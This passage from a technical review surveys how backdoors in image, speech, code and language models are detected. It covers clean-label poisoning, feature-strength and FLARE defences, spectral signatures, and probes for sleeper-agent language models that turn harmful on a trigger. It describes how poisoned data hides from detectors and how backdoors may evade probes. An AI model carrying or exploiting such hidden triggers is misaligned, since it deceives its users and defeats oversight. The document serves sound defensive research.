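Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make the stronger claim that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained network more likely to predict "cat". Triggers can also arise without an attacker. Networks trained on the ordinary ImageNet data tend to predict "tennis ball" when someone adds a small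 tennis ball to a picture, and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer".

An attacker could paste hats onto the cats in a dataset, or people could photograph their cats in hats and happen to produce the same pictures. The datasets would be identical, so training would give the same network and the same clusters. A detector that uses only the data and the network must return the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

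The argument is strongest for clean-label attacks. In a dirty-label attack, a person can see that a truck has been labelled as a deer, so assuming that labels should match content is enough to expose the poison. That is still an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence relies on one. Latent methods assume that poisoned samples separate from clean ones, which the attacks of Qi and colleagues were built to prevent. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, which is false when the trigger is a hat, or that poisoned samples do not help the network classify clean images, which can be false in a clean-label attack.

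Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate their claim with examples but do not prove it. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related result. Their detector must decide whether a dataset contains examples from a second, unknown distribution. That distribution has a total variation distance of at least 1 − β from the clean one. If there are infinitely many possible examples and β is above zero, every detector faces some case where it does no better than a coin toss, even if it knows the clean distribution exactly. With a finite number |X| of possible examples, an error rate of α requires a training set of roughly

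√(β|X| · ln(1/2α))

examples. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, with β = 0.1 and α = 5%, that number has about 3,700 digits.

The square root comes from the same reasoning as the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of |X| possibilities, and the attacker draws only from a secret tenth of them. The attacker's examples can be detected only through repeats, which are rare until the sample size nears the square root of the number of possibilities.

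The theorem covers the worst case and does not require the planted examples to produce a working backdoor. In the example just given, a network would have no pattern to learn. The result rules out a universal detector but has little bearing on triggers simple enough for a network to learn from a few hundred images. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific settings.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

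Since some assumption is necessary, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one tied to the attack's success. They define a feature φ as any function that gives 1 or 0 for each input, such as "contains cat ears" or "contains the trigger". Its support is the set of training examples for which it gives 1. To measure its effect, they train networks on random subsets of the data and record the margin, which is the score of an example's given label minus the highest other score. Let g_φ(k) be the average margin on examples with the feature when exactly k other such examples were in the training subset. The strength of the feature is

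s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k).

If the average margin on triggered images rises from −4.0 to −3.9 when the subset contains 101 poisoned samples instead of 100, the trigger's strength at 100 is 0.1.

Let p be the number of poisoned samples and α the share of the data in each subset. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that, at k = αp, the trigger is stronger than every other feature with p supporting examples by at least some δ > 0. They reason that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker one.

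They also point out that a working backdoor must raise the margin from a low value with no poisoned samples to a high value with all p of them, so its strength must be large for some number in between, though not necessarily at αp. In one experiment with 5% of the training set poisoned, half the poisoned samples were more than enough to teach the trigger, so adding another changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem.

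Khaddaj and colleagues approximate the margin on an example z as a sum of weights, one for each training example in the subset, because measuring every possible feature directly would be infeasible. The strength of a feature at z is then roughly the average weight of the examples with the feature minus the average weight of those without it. If two examples with the feature have weights of 3 and 1, and two without it have weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the estimated strength is 2 − 0 = 2.

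The algorithm looks for the set of images that most strongly support one another:

1. Train 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data and fit the weights.
2. Guess a set size and pick a random set of that size. Swap one member for one outsider whenever this raises the total estimated strength within the set, choosing the best swap each time.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times for each of several sizes.
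4. Score each image by how often it ends up in the final sets, with smaller sets counting more.
5. Delete the 10% of images with the highest scores and retrain.

The guarantee applies to an exact search with the correct p, which is too slow to run. If each estimated strength is within E of the true one, the poisoned set is the unique best set whenever δ > 2pE. (The proof seems to need only δ > 2E, because the advantage and the error both add up over the same p examples.)

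Even the weaker condition is hard to meet. Any set of p images counts as the support of some feature, including the poisoned set with one member replaced by a clean image. This report estimates that such a feature is weaker than the backdoor by only about 2/p, or 0.3% for 750 poisoned samples. δ cannot exceed this, so E would have to be below about 0.13% of the backdoor's strength. In practice, finding 749 of the 750 samples would be almost as good as finding all of them, so the algorithm can work well without meeting the condition.

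The table shows accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 test images, measured against their true labels, so higher is better. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier defence by other researchers that assumes training on poisoned samples does not improve performance on clean images.

| Attack | Poisoned share | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Feature strength |
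|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 2. Dirty-label | 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 3. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 4. Dirty-label | 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| 5. Clean-label | 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| 6. Clean-label | 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
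| 7. Clean-label, simpler version | 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| 8. Clean-label, simpler version | 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Khaddaj and colleagues define the poisoned share as a fraction of the whole training set. At 10%, a clean-label attack would have to poison every image in its target class, so the rates given for clean-label attacks may be fractions of the target class instead.

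Only the feature-strength method works in all eight cases. Inverse self-paced learning does slightly better in the first six but leaves much of the backdoor in the last. Feature strength lowers clean accuracy more, by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points compared with at most 0.9. Its scores ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 74% to 96% of the time, and these ranking errors probably explain why the researchers deleted so many images.

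### Triggers in networks that nobody poisoned

Natural triggers are common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the internet for fixed changes to the input that force a chosen label, and found 315. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the network assign 93.8% of validation images to the target class. In a film-review classifier, the single word "tomatoes" changed the predicted label for 90% of test sentences.

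Triggers built to work on three CIFAR-10 networks also worked on networks with other designs, in most cases more than 70% of the time. Tao and colleagues conclude that the dataset is the main cause, because different networks learn the same superficial features from it. This agrees with the view that a trigger is simply a feature.

They then ran activation clustering on groups of ImageNet images, some clean and some with natural triggers added. The silhouette scores did not distinguish the two, and many clean groups scored higher than groups with triggered images. A defender using this score would have raised false alarms on clean data and missed the triggers. Their explanation is that natural triggers exploit features the network uses for ordinary images, so the triggered images blend in with clean ones. However, a low silhouette score is poor evidence of blending, and ImageNet has only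 50 validation images per class, which makes the scores noisy. The result is stronger evidence that the silhouette score did not reliably detect these triggers.

### What a filter deletes

Filters that delete a fixed number of images are certain to delete clean ones. With a limit of 250 poisoned samples, spectral signatures deletes 3,750 CIFAR-10 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean, or 7% of all clean images. A limit of 500 doubles that share to 14%. In the experiments of Khaddaj and colleagues with 1.5% poisoning, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images were clean, or 8.6% of the clean data. In the second experiment, they deleted 20% of the data, including at least 15.8% of the clean data.

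Neither paper reports which clean images were removed, but they are unlikely to be a random sample. Spectral signatures is designed to pick out outliers. Feature strength tends to be high for small groups in which training on some members greatly helps the network classify the others. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong natural feature. They also note that many features important for accuracy occur in only a few training examples.

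If a subgroup makes up 0.1% of the test data, misclassifying all of it lowers average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so average accuracy would hardly reveal the damage. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that optimising average prediction can conceal errors in a small subgroup. Evaluating a poison filter therefore requires measuring false positives separately within known rare groups. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost no defence papers report false positives on clean models.

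A trusted set of clean images helps distinguish a natural subgroup from poison only if it includes images from that subgroup. A random set of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of missing a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of the data. If it misses the subgroup, a method that learns normal variation from the set could mistake that subgroup for poison.

Testing clusters on the same data that produced them exaggerates the differences between them, as Bi and colleagues explain. One method from cell biology addresses this by generating artificial data with a single group, running the whole analysis on it, and using the differences that appear as a baseline. A defender could do the same for each class. This would help rule out clusters that aren't real, but a real cluster could still be a natural subgroup, such as a rare breed, rather than a set of poisoned examples.

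A defender can also weaken a trigger without deciding where it came from. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on images with patch triggers generated during training. This reduced the success rate of natural patch triggers from 95.0% to 26.9% and clean accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%. Triggers that replace half the picture with part of another image still worked every time.

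## 2023 to 2026: Separation beyond image classifiers with one target class

Most of the methods described so far look for poison inside one class, where clean images outnumber triggered ones with the same label. Some attacks poison every class. Models that transcribe speech or write text often have no classes, so researchers must first decide which clean examples to compare with the poisoned ones.

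### When every class receives poison

In an all-to-all attack, the attacker gives triggered images from each class the label of the next class, so planes are labeled as cars, cars as birds, and the last class as the first. In an untargeted attack, the attacker gives each poisoned image a random label, because the only goal is to make the network misclassify it.

Elementary algebra rules out one way of encoding an all-to-all backdoor. Suppose the trigger adds the same vector b to every representation. It then adds d_k = w_k·b to the score of class k, whatever the image shows. To turn class k into class k + 1, it must raise the score of k + 1 by more than the score of k, so d_{k+1} must exceed d_k. Going once around ten classes would require

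d_1 < d_2 < … < d_10 < d_1,

which is impossible. The attack would fail on at least one class, apart from images that the network already misclassifies, so its success rate could be little more than 90%. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, measured about 93% for one all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10. The displacement in that network must therefore have depended on the content of the image.

All-to-all backdoors are also slower to learn, since a network has to distinguish planes from other classes before it can label triggered planes as cars. In the first ten epochs, the success rate of all-to-all attacks stayed below clean accuracy, while that of attacks with one target class quickly approached 100%.

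Hou and colleagues made t-SNE plots of 2,000 training images at several depths of a ResNet-18. With the BadNets patch, poisoned and clean images separated in the early and middle layers under both kinds of attack, but the separation faded in the deep layers under the all-to-all attack. With WaNet's warping, the all-to-all attack produced clear separation in almost no layers.

These plots pool all ten classes, which makes them a poor test of separation in the last hidden layer. Late layers group images by label, so the poisoned images in an all-to-all attack fall into ten groups. Each group could still contain a small, separate cluster of poisoned images.

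In untargeted attacks, triggered images may be separated from clean ones even at the end of the network. If the labels of triggered images are random, the network minimises its expected loss on a new triggered image by giving every class the same probability. Clean images usually have one dominant score, so the two kinds of image should have different representations. Poisoned training images could be an exception, because the network can memorise their individual labels.

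The next table compares activation clustering, which uses the last hidden layer, with FLARE, the method Hou and colleagues propose. The attacker poisoned 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set.

| Attack mode | Poison found by activation clustering | Poison found by FLARE | Clean images flagged by FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target class (8 attacks) | 0% for two attacks, 90% to 99.9% for six | 98.1% to 100% | At most 0.02% |
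| All-to-all (7 attacks) | At most 0.04% | 95.8% to 100% | At most 0.27% |
| Untargeted (7 attacks) | At most 0.7% | 80.5% to 100% | At most 0.10% |

The false alarms suggest that poisoned and clean images are not mixed in the last hidden layer, although the second column seems to show that they are. In the all-to-all attacks, activation clustering deleted about 10% of the clean images on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and about 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. Each is almost exactly one class's share. Retraining on the remaining CIFAR-10 data lowered accuracy by nine to ten percentage points, as expected if the network had lost a class.

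The method therefore appears to have split one class almost perfectly into clean and poisoned images and then deleted the clean ones. If it had also deleted the poisoned images in that class, it would have found about 10% of all poisoned images on CIFAR-10. The figures for WaNet show the same pattern, even though its plots looked unpromising. This is an inference from totals, but it makes the near-zero detection rates weak evidence against separation.

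FLARE avoids the choice of a single layer or class:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record every channel's activations in every hidden layer.
2. Convert each activation to a measure of how common its value is in that channel, and keep the least common value.
3. Join these values across all layers, compress them with UMAP and cluster the whole dataset by density.
4. Drop the last layer and repeat, until the larger of the two main clusters holds together over a wide enough range of densities.
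5. Flag whichever of the two clusters holds together over the wider range.

FLARE includes the fourth step because late layers separate clean images by class, and the resulting clusters can hide the poisoned one. This step may discard the last hidden layer, so FLARE's high detection rates do not show that poisoned and clean images are separate there.

### Speech: a cluster hidden by larger differences

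In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied a model that answers questions about recordings. An audio encoder turns the sound into vectors, a connector adapts them, and a small language model writes the answer. The trigger was the click of a typewriter. In separate attacks, it made the model transcribe any recording as "This is a malicious sentence", or describe the speaker as angry, female or 25 years old. With the main encoder, the attacks succeeded 94% to 99% of the time.

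For emotion and gender, the researchers could examine the target class as usual. For age, they pooled speakers aged 18 to 32, with the target age in the middle. Transcription has no classes because different recordings usually have different texts, so they built a single class from 10,000 clean recordings and 500 poisoned ones.

They then reduced the audio encoder's output to 20 principal components and ran 2-means, which failed to isolate the poisoned examples in any of the four attacks. The clusters mostly followed the speaker's gender instead. In the age attack, for example, one cluster was 98% male and only 35% poisoned. A plot of two principal components showed no poisoned cluster for that attack either.

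With four clusters, however, k-means put the poisoned recordings into a cluster of their own in all four attacks. Fortier and colleagues conclude that poisoned samples are not directly separable in a model trained on several tasks. The results better support the more limited conclusion that the poisoned recordings were separate from the clean ones, but that this was not the largest division in the data.

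This can happen easily because, as with the merged cats and dogs, an even split adds far more variance than a small group at the same distance. Poisoned recordings make up 4.8% of the transcription group. If men and women are equally common, gender adds more variance than the poison whenever the gap between the male and female means is more than about 43% of the gap between the poisoned and clean means.

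A defender would still have trouble using the four-cluster result. The researchers found the number four by trial and error, and nothing shows which cluster is the poisoned one. In the emotion data, where actors read the same 12 sentences, 84% of one cluster consisted of people saying "It's eleven o'clock".

These results are for the audio encoder, and separation there does not always last until the output. Fortier and colleagues froze a poisoned encoder and trained the other two parts on clean data. After the connector, recordings with and without the click had almost identical representations in the transcription, age and gender attacks, and the backdoors no longer worked. In the emotion attack, some difference remained (average cosine similarity 0.93), and the backdoor still worked 63.5% of the time.

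### Code: how many directions to examine

Code summarisation models write a sentence describing what a function does, so they have no classes. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) treated the whole training set as one group and tested three kinds of trigger. Fixed triggers insert the same useless code every time, grammatical triggers vary the inserted code at random, and adaptive triggers rename variables differently in each function.

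In tests with 5% of the training set poisoned, spectral signatures were used to delete as many examples as the attacker had poisoned. This removed 91% of the poisoned examples with fixed triggers and 89% of those with grammatical triggers, but only 2.7% of those with adaptive triggers, compared with about 5% for random deletion.

Activation clustering failed for all three triggers, much as it did on speech. The smaller cluster held 42% to 48% of the data. It contained no poisoned examples for the fixed trigger and, judging by the published shares, nearly all of them for the grammatical trigger. In both cases the poisoned examples stayed together, while 2-means split the clean data between the two clusters.

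*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tests whether different settings would improve the spectral signature method. It compares 28 settings on nine attacks (three triggers at three poisoning rates), varying the number of singular vectors, the model that supplies the representations, and the share of data deleted. The usual default is to use ten singular vectors and delete a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate.

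The paper reports that a setting other than the default worked best against six of the nine attacks, lowering attack success after retraining by an average of 41.7 percentage points. In the published table, attack success differs in only five of the six, by an average of 50 points. The largest drop was for the grammatical trigger at 5% poisoning, from 100% with the default to 4.3%. But these are the best of 28 results, and a defender would not know in advance which setting to choose.

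The best number of singular vectors depended on the poisoning rate. The table shows average attack success after deletion and retraining, so lower is better.

| Share of whole training set poisoned | 1 to 3 singular vectors | 10 to 50 singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

Only the first row shows a clear difference, because the confidence intervals overlap in the other two. At a 1% poisoning rate, the poison may add too little variance for its direction to rank among the top three, but that direction should rank higher as the rate increases.

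Every setting deleted 10% or 15% of the data. At 1% poisoning, this is enough to delete every poisoned example even if at least nine clean examples are mistakenly deleted for each one. At 10% poisoning, it is enough only if at most one clean example is deleted for every two poisoned ones. The high attack success in the last row therefore does not imply that the groups overlap.

The published figures also show that adaptive triggers can be easy to separate. At 5% poisoning, deleting 15% of the data with the best settings left a dataset that was 99.67% to 99.83% clean, which means the method removed 94% to 97% of the poisoned examples for all three triggers. The adaptive backdoor then stopped working, while the fixed one still succeeded 28% of the time even though only about 3% of its poisoned examples were left.

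Results were less encouraging in a small test on the newer model Qwen2.5-Coder. At 1% poisoning, examining 50 singular vectors instead of 10 halved attack success for the adaptive trigger (25% to 12.5%) and the grammatical trigger (100% to 50%), but the fixed trigger still worked every time. For the grammatical trigger, the remaining data was 99.9568% clean with both settings, so better detection probably does not explain the drop in attack success.

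### Language models: clusters without labels

Text classifiers have ordinary classes, and activation clustering worked perfectly on poisoned film reviews in a 2018 experiment. Generative language models have no ordinary classes. They generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the last hidden state at each position determines the probabilities of the next token. The closest equivalent to a class is the set of positions that lead to the same next token.

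Small image classifiers with more features in the last hidden layer than classes must have directions in that layer that don't affect their probabilities. Llama-2-7B may have none, because it has 4,096 features and 32,000 possible tokens. Triggered and clean prompts can still have different hidden states and lead to the same next token, but the difference may have to change the probabilities of some tokens.

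Separation also depends on which token's hidden state is examined. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions correctly and to add a malicious link after the answer if the prompt contained a trigger. At the end of the prompt, the next token is the start of the correct answer with or without the trigger, so the backdoor only has to change the model's prediction once that answer is complete.

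CUBE clusters learned representations by density, according to *GradSentry* (2026). Applied to the last hidden states of the training examples, it found every poisoned example in all 12 tested combinations of dataset and trigger. But its F1 scores were only 25% to 70%. With 10% of the data poisoned, those scores imply that it also discarded roughly 10% to 66% of the clean examples.

In a plot of one dataset, the clean examples formed two distant clusters, and so did the poisoned ones. Natural divisions in the clean data could therefore explain many of the false alarms. Wu and colleagues computed CUBE's silhouette scores of 0.35 to 0.67 for the clusters that CUBE found, not for the true groups, so the scores don't show whether this explanation is correct.

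The paper's own method instead clusters the gradients of the output layer's weights, and reached F1 scores of 93% to 100%. These gradients are computed before the model has trained on the poisoned data, so the result cannot show how a backdoored model represents triggers. The gradients also depend on the text of the answers, and every poisoned answer contains the same added sentence.

As with images, clustering becomes harder when poisoned samples are rare. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that false alarms rose sharply as the share of poisoned samples fell from 5% to 1%, although its method clustered text features, not hidden states.

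Results in two other papers seem to conflict on where triggered prompts lie. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), t-SNE plots of the final layer's state at the last prompt token show triggered prompts in clusters well away from ordinary ones. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) finds that adding a trigger to harmful prompts moves them toward harmless prompts and away from the same harmful prompts without the trigger.

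The second result is expected, since that backdoor is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Harmless prompts, which the model already answers, therefore correspond to the target class. Triggered prompts can move most of the way toward the harmless ones and still form a cluster beside them, as triggered images did in Granziol's measurements.

### Language models: directions found with labels

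Fitting a classifier to labelled prompts is much easier than finding a cluster without labels, because the classifier can use any direction that distinguishes the groups, even one that accounts for little of the total variance. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the last-layer states of three backdoored models that act as agents. The classifiers distinguished contexts with a trigger from those without one with over 96% accuracy on held-out data, where guessing would give 50%.

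Part of that accuracy may be unrelated to the backdoor. When the trigger appeared in the agent's observations, a classifier did better than chance even on the text before the trigger. An unusual phrase in the prompt would probably also change the hidden activations of a language model without a backdoor.

A direction can also come from labelled examples that contain no triggers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully if it gives 2024. They computed

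u = (mean state for "true" prompts) − (mean state for "false" prompts),

using generic pairs of prompts, such as ones about whether the model is doing something dangerous. They then scored new prompts by their projection onto u. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the reported AUROC was above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than one that does not, so guessing gives 50%. The same paper warns that the result may not carry over to other model families or to backdoors trained to evade the probe.

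Later tests support that warning. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions taken from one backdoor could detect others in six language models. The difference between the mean states of triggered and clean prompts gave AUROCs of 47% to 67%, and their version of MacDiarmid's probe gave 53% to 74%.

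Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a hidden state as a long list of mostly zero features, gave better results. The best single feature reached 70% to 87%, but picking it requires knowing which prompts are triggered. A classifier trained on ten features from one backdoor reached 60% to 81% on the others. Each backdoor could separate triggered prompts from clean ones along its own direction, so the low scores for transferred directions do not show that the two are mixed.

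The table lists the main results by setting.

| Setting | What plays the role of a class | Was there separation? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, all-to-all | Each class, with poison from the class before it | Faded in deep layers for BadNets and was hardly visible for WaNet, but deletion totals suggest a clean split in at least one class | t-SNE; 2-means on the last hidden layer |
| Images, untargeted | Each class, with poison from all classes | Yes in early and middle layers for BadNets | t-SNE |
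| Speech, transcription | 10,000 clean recordings plus 500 poisoned ones | Not with two clusters, yes with four | k-means on the audio encoder's output |
| Speech, emotion and gender | The target label | Not with two clusters, yes with four | k-means on the audio encoder's output |
| Speech, age | Speakers aged 18 to 32 | Not with two clusters, yes with four | k-means on the audio encoder's output |
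| Code summaries | The whole training set | Yes with the best settings, often not with the default | Spectral signatures |
| Question answering, Llama-2-7B | The whole training set | Partly: all poison found, with many false alarms | Density clustering of last hidden states |
| Language models, triggered and ordinary prompts | All ordinary prompts | Yes | t-SNE of the final layer |
| Language-model agents | Contexts without a trigger | Yes, above 96% accuracy | Linear classifier trained on labelled triggers |
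| Sleeper agents | None; generic pairs of prompts supply the direction | Yes, AUROC above 99% | Difference of means, without triggers |
| Language models, direction from another backdoor | Clean prompts | Weak, AUROC 47% to 67% | Difference of means, with labelled triggers |
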